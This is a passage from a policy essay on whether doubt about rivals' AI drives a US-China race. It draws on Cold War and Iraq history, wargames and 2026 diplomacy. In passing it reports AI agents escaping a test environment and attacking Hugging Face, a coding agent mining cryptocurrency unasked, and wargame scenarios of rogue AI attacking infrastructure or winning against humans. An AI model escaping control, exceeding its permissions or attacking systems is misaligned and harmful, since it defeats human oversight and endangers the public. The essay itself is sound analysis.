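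### The exercise of November 1983

In 1981 the KGB ordered its officers abroad to watch for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, such as lights burning late in government buildings. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later described how officers sent alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. These reports gave Moscow more reason to fear an attack.

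From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put some of its nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the American air force's intelligence chief in Europe, noticed unusual activity but advised against raising the American alert level. The exercise ended and the Soviet aircraft stood down.

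American intelligence concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. In 1990, a secret review for the president's intelligence advisory board took the opposite view. It found that the United States might have unwittingly put relations on a hair trigger, and that Perroots had acted on instinct, without knowing how worried the Soviets were.

Nate Jones, who published many of the declassified documents, thinks the danger was real. Simon Miles, who worked in Eastern European archives, argued in 2020 that Soviet intelligence knew Able Archer was an exercise and that the war scare is largely a myth. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, has said he reported that no attack was coming. There is good evidence that some aircraft went on alert but much weaker evidence that leaders in Moscow expected an attack. Many of the Soviet records that could settle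 the question remain closed.

Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sees strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. Able Archer fits that claim because it did not lead to war. But if Jones is right, it also shows how much may depend on an officer who has several days to notice the other side's nervousness and decides to do nothing. If AI agents were attacking a defender's networks, the defender might have only hours to decide how to respond.

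### Iraq, which could not prove a negative

Iraq destroyed its stocks of chemical and biological weapons, mostly in 1991. It did much of this secretly, without inspectors or full records, so it had little proof to offer when the United Nations demanded an account of the missing material. In October 2002 American intelligence judged that Iraq still had such weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors returned that November, visited hundreds of sites, found no stockpiles and asked for months more to continue. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country for well over a year and also found none.

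Iraq's conduct after 1991 had made its denials hard to believe. Saddam Hussein was protecting himself from inspectors who might help to overthrow him, and the Survey Group's final report argued that he also wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. In a 2020 article, the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer emphasized other obstacles more. She argued that Iraqi leaders had lied so often that a full confession seemed likely to bring new punishment, and that they struggled to make their own officials cooperate with the inspectors. If she is right, Iraq could not have reassured its enemies quickly even after Saddam decided to try.

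Scholars also disagree about the American side. Some think political pressure on the analysts caused the failure. In a later study, Jervis found the analysts far too confident, but he thought their conclusion was a reasonable inference from the evidence and that they would probably have reached a similar one without pressure. Competent people looked at an innocent state's behaviour and found that guilt explained it best, which on his reading is the most worrying feature of the case.

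Ignorance inside Saddam's regime also made inspections less reliable. In late 2002 he reportedly surprised his senior generals by telling them that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. If an inspector had interviewed those generals a few months earlier, they could have given sincere but false testimony.

### When states held back

States have often feared a rival's weapon without attacking. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Some prominent people, including a few generals, argued for using the monopoly before it ended. Marc Trachtenberg has shown that this view was more common among officials than earlier historians had thought. But no president came close to ordering an attack.

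The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, partly out of moral revulsion against an unprovoked nuclear war. It also had only 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later, probably too few to defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun western Europe in reply. American officials also thought they had time. In July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. With a correct estimate, officials would have known that their nuclear monopoly was about to end. As the earlier arithmetic showed, attacking can look better than waiting at such a time, so the CIA's error may have helped to keep the peace.

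The United States came closer to attacking China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, ask how Khrushchev would feel about action to stop China from building a bomb. Khrushchev showed no interest. Over the next year officials considered air strikes, sabotage by Chinese Nationalist agents and joint action with the Soviet Union. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, and China tested its bomb a month later.

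Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had made some of the best arguments against a strike. He thought that a small Chinese force would not greatly change the balance of power, that an attack would only delay the programme, and that it would do serious political damage. In the attack threshold from the previous section, these arguments correspond to a low *L*, a low *s* and a high *K*. He was probably right about *s*. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and suspected that a plant at Baotou was producing it. The bomb used uranium, so a strike on Baotou could have killed many people without stopping the test. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, who reconstructed these debates from declassified files, found that Kennedy had taken the idea of a strike very seriously. It is less clear that he would have ordered one without Soviet support.

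Great powers have sometimes accepted much larger losses. Britain let the United States replace it as the leading power in the first half of the twentieth century. Several European empires gave up most of their colonies without a major war, though France fought long wars in Indochina and Algeria. The Soviet Union accepted its own dissolution in 1991 while it still had thousands of nuclear weapons. American research on missile defence, which in theory threatened the Soviet deterrent, did not provoke an attack, possibly because the defences never worked well enough to matter.

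These cases show that a state facing a loss of power can choose to accept it, but most of them are poor guides to an AI race. Britain expected to remain safe in a world led by the United States, and the Soviet Union fell apart mainly for internal reasons. Graham Allison studied 16 cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and counted 12 that ended in war. Critics dispute his choice of cases, and few of the 16 involved nuclear weapons on both sides.

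The two nuclear cases are the most relevant. In both, the United States chose not to attack, even though it lacked reliable information about its rival. An attack looked risky and unlikely to work, and, at least in 1964, the rival's weapon did not look decisive. Leaders who believed a rival's AI would soon let it disarm them would have the first two reasons for restraint but not the third.

### Simulated races

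Role-play also offers evidence about situations that have no precedent. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu, in a race to build advanced AI. Facilitators ran 43 games over about four years, up to 2024. Competition between the teams tended to destabilise the simulated world. They often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them last. Hacking mattered a great deal because a team could steal what it had failed to develop. An unexpected crisis could also change the course of a game. Games that ended well nearly always involved cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

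These outcomes fit the argument that doubt leads to racing, but they are not independent evidence for it. The designers made the game both to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risks, and they decided how dangerous its AI would be. The players also had to imagine many developments that have since happened.

In RAND's exercises, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the US president's senior security advisers in a crisis that has already begun. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a cyberattack has taken over vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, and has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

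RAND ran this scenario four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former officials. In every run, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also prevent China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed an escaped AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They realised they could hardly do both, and said that fear of further attacks would push them towards more aggressive measures.

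This is the clearest evidence available that officials might respond to an accident and an attack in opposite ways. Smith and colleagues report that players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications and isolating possibly infected data centres. These steps would threaten nobody and could give investigators more time. The game allowed a week to find the culprit, which was fairly realistic, since OpenAI identified its own agents nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began.

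An exercise in which it was unclear who was ahead divided the players more sharply. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots", in which American intelligence learns that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months, and then an American company claims to have built it already. The players had to judge whether either claim was technically believable. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to hold back its progress or speed up their own, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who expected whoever reached AGI first to gain a lasting advantage wanted to act more aggressively and bypass the government's normal procedures.

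Everyone in a given run had the same briefing, so the information alone did not determine their choices. The players differed in how large they thought the first mover's advantage would be and how much they feared the technology itself. This supports the claim that belief in a decisive advantage drives the pressure to race. It also suggests that a government's policy could change greatly if a few of its advisers changed.

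In another exercise, designed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, one player acts as the AI and draws its goals from a range that includes aligned and misaligned ones. In one game, a capable American government that took the danger very seriously led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China was the capable and worried power, but it had much less leverage over the other players than the United States did, and the AI won easily. Two games prove little, but they raise the possibility that a safety-minded government can do much less about a race if it is not in the lead.

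### What role-play can and cannot show

By the autumn of 2025 RAND had run 52 exercises with nine scenarios, taking more than 1,400 hours of players' time. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the later total of exercises in the hundreds. Rich Girven, describing the programme for RAND, said its goal was "not prediction but preparedness". More runs make it easier to see what players repeatedly ask for, but the results cannot be treated as probabilities, because the designers choose the crisis and, in part, the players.

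The small number of games is a further limit. If officials would attack in three out of ten real crises of a certain kind, and players behaved exactly like officials, there would still be about a 24 per cent chance that no group attacked in four runs. If officials would make a choice one time in twenty, there would be about an 11 per cent chance that no group made it in 43 games. If no catastrophe occurs in a set of games, that is therefore weak evidence that it would not happen in reality.

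The RAND exercises described here also had no Chinese team. They can show how Americans might react to a threat, but not whether China would read that reaction as an attack and respond in kind, which is the core of a security dilemma. Intelligence Rising does have rival teams, but its facilitators can supply facts that no real government would have. RAND's facilitators do this too when they tell the players in the second half that a rogue AI was responsible, which a real president might never learn for certain.

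People may also behave differently when nobody can die, though Cold War wargames don't suggest that they become more reckless. Reid Pauly, an American political scientist, studied declassified American wargames from that period and found that senior officials were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in play. Real leaders were reluctant too, so games may be a fair guide to what officials are unwilling to do. They are probably a worse guide to mistakes that build up over months, such as the inflated missile estimates, because a two-hour exercise is too short for such mistakes to develop.

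### A count can be corrected

Satellite photographs could disprove the missile gap because missiles were large, needed physical sites and were hard to disguise. If the Soviet Union had had 200 of them, satellites would almost certainly have found many more than they did, so the photographs were strong evidence that it had fewer. Photographs can also correct a mistaken count of data centres, but not a mistaken belief about whether the AI inside them is aligned.

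Because military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart, Vaynman and Volpe propose in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel". It would require military AI to be recognisable, for example through separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. Inspectors would again have something to count, but they still could not tell from this whether the AI was aligned.

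Biological weapons are a closer parallel to AI than missiles are, because the Soviet Biopreparat institutes looked much like ordinary laboratories from above. Western governments learned the scale of the work only when Vladimir Pasechnik defected, about 15 years after it had begun. An engineer who defected from an AI project could likewise tell a rival government how large the project was, what orders it had received and which tests its model had failed. But unlike Pasechnik, who knew what his institute was making, the engineer might not know whether the model was aligned.

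After the invasion of Iraq, search teams could go wherever they liked, and they eventually established that the suspected weapons stockpiles did not exist. A state that went to war over a rival's AI and captured the rival's data centres could take the model's weights, question its developers and run any test it wanted, but it might still not know whether the AI had been aligned.

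## Whether the United States and China behave as the argument predicts

The United States and China are the best available test of the argument. They lead the world in AI, both have nuclear weapons, and neither can check whether the other's systems are aligned. If the argument fits them, their conduct in 2025 and 2026 should show four things:

1. Each government reads the other side's safety proposals as bids for advantage.
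2. Each gives the lack of verification as a reason not to slow down.
3. Secrecy and the denial of technology grow.
4. Each fears that the other's AI is misaligned, and not only that it is capable.

Two rivals might suspect each other's proposals, demand proof and hoard technology even if neither had heard of alignment. Fear of the other side's misaligned AI is more specific to the argument, so of the four predictions it is the most useful test.

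### How each side hears safety proposals

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. He also wanted the United States and its partners "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" to give themselves room to slow down (quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*). He favoured blocking US sales of chip-making equipment to China and having the United States act against chip smuggling, Chinese use of remote data centres, and distillation (training a model on the answers of someone else's model), according to an analysis in Hindustan Times, *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*.

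Both governments objected on Monday 14 September. China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" that only China was happy about, and added: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Each government seems to have focused on the part of the idea that would hurt it, Trump on a slowdown that would let China catch up and Chinese officials on controls that would stop China from catching up.

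This is weaker evidence for a security dilemma than it looks. Amodei's plan openly included steps to hold China back, so Chinese officials could dislike it without misreading it.

A proposal simply to talk is a fairer test, and it has also met suspicion. Hindustan Times reports that China worries that talk of AI safety is a pretext for preserving the American lead, and that it often asked for looser chip controls as a condition for discussing AI. American officials allege that China sends spies to unofficial meetings of academics and retired officials. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that former American officials recommended official talks partly because the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to send delegates with only prepared talking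 points, a practice American veterans of earlier talks complain about.

The suspicion has limits. In September both governments accepted a channel for reporting AI incidents, which would not change who was ahead.

### Verification as a reason not to slow down

David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, made the verification argument bluntly on Fox News. He said that China had already rejected a slowdown and that, unlike with the Soviet Union, "we don't have trust and we can't verify". This is too sweeping, because inspectors could probably monitor the largest computing sites, and an agreement to slow down could apply to those sites even if inspectors couldn't tell whether the models inside were aligned. Sacks could reply that China has not agreed to let anyone inspect them.

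Better verification probably would not change Trump's mind either. He said that he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins". A government that thinks this way would keep racing even if inspectors confirmed that China had stopped, which is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Alex Capri of the National University of Singapore also calls the contest between the two countries a prisoner's dilemma.

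Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gives a slightly different reason. He said in September that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Someone who thinks falling behind would be that bad might accept mutual restraint, but only if he were nearly certain that China was complying, and ordinary inspections would probably not make him that certain.

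Chinese officials and commentators seem to object instead because they doubt that the United States would bind its own companies. They want evidence about American law rather than about American models. Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, wrote before the September summit that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that its safety rules worked on its own developers. Hindustan Times adds that China wants an equal say in what counts as a threat.

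Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank in Beijing, has made a more relevant complaint, that American models are closed. Most of the leading ones are, while Chinese companies offer many of theirs openly, so Americans can download and test Chinese models but Chinese researchers cannot do the same in return. This imbalance is real, although open weights would not show what either army uses, as an earlier section explained. The complaint also serves China's interests, because its laboratories would like to know how the American models work.

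### Secrecy and the denial of technology

American efforts to keep AI technology from China have grown, though not steadily. In 2025 the White House published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*, but late that year the government decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip though not the company's best. Rendall and colleagues take that decision as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race.

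The November 2026 chip rules weaken that evidence. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Their effect could depend heavily on enforcement. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* notes that both routes are now under scrutiny.

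The two countries have also quarrelled over the copying of AI models. On 8 September the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American ones, probably with their government's knowledge. China's commerce ministry called distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, normal industry practice and threatened to retaliate if the United States punished the laboratories. Two days later Anthropic said that some Chinese laboratories had routed users to its model Claude to collect the exchanges for training. It added that users from China's armed forces and defence companies had entered weapons plans. If that is true, an American company has seen Chinese military secrets, and Beijing has its own reason to restrict what crosses the border.

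It is less clear that secrecy has grown than that denial has. Chinese companies compete by giving models away, and Bessent has said that the United States needs more open models to counter them. Competition for customers therefore discourages secrecy. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

China's response to the November rules doesn't look like a spiral either. Its commerce ministry said the rules violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures. Yet on 24 November it extended a pause in its own export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said China was being patient because American agencies have different practices and Washington was still deciding what it wanted, though he added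 that China still had many options. Zhou allowed for an innocent explanation of a hostile act, whereas Dean Acheson in 1949 could imagine only a guilty reason for a rival's alarm.

### Fear that the other side's AI will escape

American politicians talk about Chinese AI mainly as something China might use. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that hurried regulation would lose the race. In November Bessent described an American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. None of them was worrying that China might lose control of its AI.

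American officials could have found grounds to worry about the alignment of Chinese AI. The Chinese company Alibaba disclosed in 2025 that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without being asked to. But Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that, although the American government sees AI as risky, its main concern about Chinese AI is technological competition.

Chinese officials have said more about loss of control. Xi Jinping warned of it in June 2026. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, has said that models should not improve themselves continuously without human involvement. After OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control". This is the closest example in the record of one state fearing the other's misaligned AI. But Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, focused on enemies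 rather than accidents in his essay of 13 September. He accused "hostile forces" of using AI to spread political rumours and warned that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons.

Most officials on both sides therefore resemble the rival in the earlier table that distrusts the other government more than its AI, so proof of alignment would do little to reassure them. Chinese officials have somewhat more reason to care about such proof, because the best-known AI escapes of 2026 involved American systems. American officials might quickly start to care if a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital.

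Fear of escaped AI, where it appears, seems to have led to talks more than to racing. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, said before the September summit that concrete joint steps might need "some accident or crisis".

### What the two governments have agreed

The dialogue began slowly. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, China's government said the leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI, but the White House did not confirm the agreement. On the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Bessent discussed AI with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.

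At the summit, the United States and China committed to a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts side by side. They match closely, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and the Chinese text calls it AI. The White House said the two sides had agreed on its wording.

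Neither text defines "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which events would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. In a VOA report on the planned channel, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. He points out that each government would first need a law or rule requiring its companies to report such incidents.

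Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, raises the harder problem of how either government would assure the other that a break-in was not a deliberate attack. A call through the channel helps only if attackers would be less likely to make it than governments with a runaway agent. Suppose the injured state thinks an attack and an accident equally likely. If 80 per cent of governments with a runaway agent would call, and 20 per cent of attackers would make the same call as cover, a call should lower the injured state's estimate of the probability of an attack from 50 to 20 per cent. If attackers would call just as often, the estimate should stay at 50 per cent.

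China may want a stricter arrangement than the United States does. Yuyuantantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese article on what the November talks should cover, proposes shared risk levels and rules on which incidents governments must report, how soon, and what information they must include. It also calls for some constraint on governments that fail to report, and a larger role for other countries. Trump told business and political leaders in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

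In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, and that he wanted no illusions about their differences. Exchanging test methods could help two governments that do not know how to check their own AI, but it would not let either government test the other's AI.

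Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this promise. Xinhua, China's state news agency, attributed a more general remark to Xi. As quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he said that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", without mentioning military operations. Trump called minimal safeguards a good thing but said that he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to the Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* from iDNES.cz.

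The military understanding therefore rests mainly on one American official's account. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be difficult even with goodwill. An officer who approves a machine's plan after ten seconds is involved in some sense, and only people inside the command centre would know how long he took. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

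Even perfect compliance would not stop the human in charge from ordering an attack. The same was true of an earlier understanding, from 2024, that committed both countries to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Trump also told Xi that they were never going to have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The remark was friendly, but it illustrates the commitment problem, because neither man can make promises for his successor.

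### November and December

Under the September texts, another exchange was due by or in November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month, so the leaders' summit in Shenzhen five days earlier apparently did not count. In the article, Gilad Abiri argues that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. It is unclear whether that meeting took place.

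Military contacts have continued. Defence officials from both countries discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a working group on dangerous encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. A memorandum on preventing accidents, which China announced after the September summit, was still unfinished. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the delay partly to disagreement inside the American government.

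In early December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the United States was not trying to strangle China or change its regime. He wanted "strategic stability" but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific. That balance would presumably be unfavourable to China, so his reassurance also gave China a reason to worry. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the Group of 20 summit in Florida later in the month.

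### What these agreements can do

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the September deal as a set of confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them talk, so that an accident is less likely to escalate. The United States and the Soviet Union used such measures during the Cold War. Lonergan argues that the deal should not be judged as arms control, because it does not limit what either country may build, alter the balance between them, or provide any means of enforcement or verification.

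She thinks both governments face a trade-off. They compete fiercely over military AI, but both fear how it could affect decisions about nuclear weapons. China's government wrote in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and damage mutual trust. It also sees AI as a danger to the Communist Party's hold on power, a worry the United States does not share.

She seems right about the deal's purpose. An incident channel can correct a false belief that an attack has begun. It does much less to address a true belief that the rival is growing stronger, so it reduces the risk of preemptive attack more than the risk of preventive attack. A government embarrassed by an escape might also choose not to use the channel.

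Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel", which needs even less trust. Each country would reduce the risks from its own AI for its own security, whatever the other does. This would work well only if each government doubted its own systems, rather than trusting its own engineers and fearing only the other country's.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They find little sign in its public statements or behavior that it wants to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American actors have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is seeking lasting dominance. Some of these actors probably believe it, and others may be exaggerating.

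Several facts fit this view. China's government tends to describe AI as a means of economic growth, and its companies aim for wide use of cheap, open models. China has about a seventh of America's computing power, by one estimate. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s because the country is trying to build its own chips, although he thinks it is many years behind. If China's government believed superintelligence was two years away and would decide everything, it would probably buy the best chips it could get.

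Some evidence supports the opposite view. Hindustan Times states, without giving a source, that Chinese laboratories are as focused on superintelligence as their American rivals. China's latest five-year plan, which Lonergan quotes, calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. The Chinese government, like the American one, has rejected calls to slow down. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. A country with less computing power may say little about superintelligence to avoid alarming the country in the lead.

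China clearly wants to be a leader in AI, and its companies may well want superintelligence. There is much less evidence that its government is organising a race to superintelligence to dominate other countries. American officials who say that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead are acting as if it were. Rendall and colleagues warn that this could make it true, because China may feel compelled to race if it decides that the United States is already racing.

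### Other explanations

The two countries' conduct matches some of the predictions better than others, and much of it has explanations that do not involve alignment.

| Prediction | United States | China | Would ordinary rivalry predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears safety proposals as bids for advantage | Often | Often | Yes |
| Cites the lack of verification | Yes, openly | Seldom; doubts American good faith instead | Yes, as an argument against limits |
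| Secrecy and denial grow | Denial has grown, with reversals | Mixed; many open models | Yes |
| Fears the other's misaligned AI | Hardly | Sometimes, since the 2026 incidents | No |

Suppose an observer sees a 50 per cent chance that doubt about alignment plays a large part in American policy. New chip controls would be likely either way, perhaps 95 per cent likely if it does and 90 per cent if it does not, so the observer should raise the estimate only to 51 per cent. American officials' silence about Chinese misalignment is stronger evidence. If that silence is 30 per cent likely when such doubt plays a large part and 90 per cent likely when it does not, the estimate should fall from 50 to 25 per cent.

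Competition for power is the simplest alternative explanation. The United States began its broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released and before most politicians had heard of alignment. Trump's slogan about winning would make sense for any technology that brought military and economic strength.

Commercial interest explains who takes which position, but it explains less of what governments decide. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry, and they compare this to earlier cases where groups with privileged information exaggerated a foreign threat. But the companies want different things. Nvidia has generally favoured selling some chips to China. Anthropic wants to stop distillation, which would protect its own product, but it also wants a slowdown, which would presumably cost it money.

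Domestic politics helps to explain the timing. The November chip rules followed the Republican Party's defeat in the midterm elections and a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and an alleged Chinese spy (China's foreign ministry calls the spying accusations groundless). Both events strengthened the Americans who wanted tougher measures. Xi has reason to keep relations calm until the Communist Party congress in 2027, which may explain China's patience better than any belief that American motives are benign. Johnson and Trump also cite China in a domestic debate, when they oppose regulating American companies.

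None of these alternatives explains the incident channel very well. Rivals have set up hotlines before, but this one makes most sense if both governments accept that an AI system might do something serious that nobody ordered. The channel is the clearest sign that doubt about controlling AI has begun to affect what they do.
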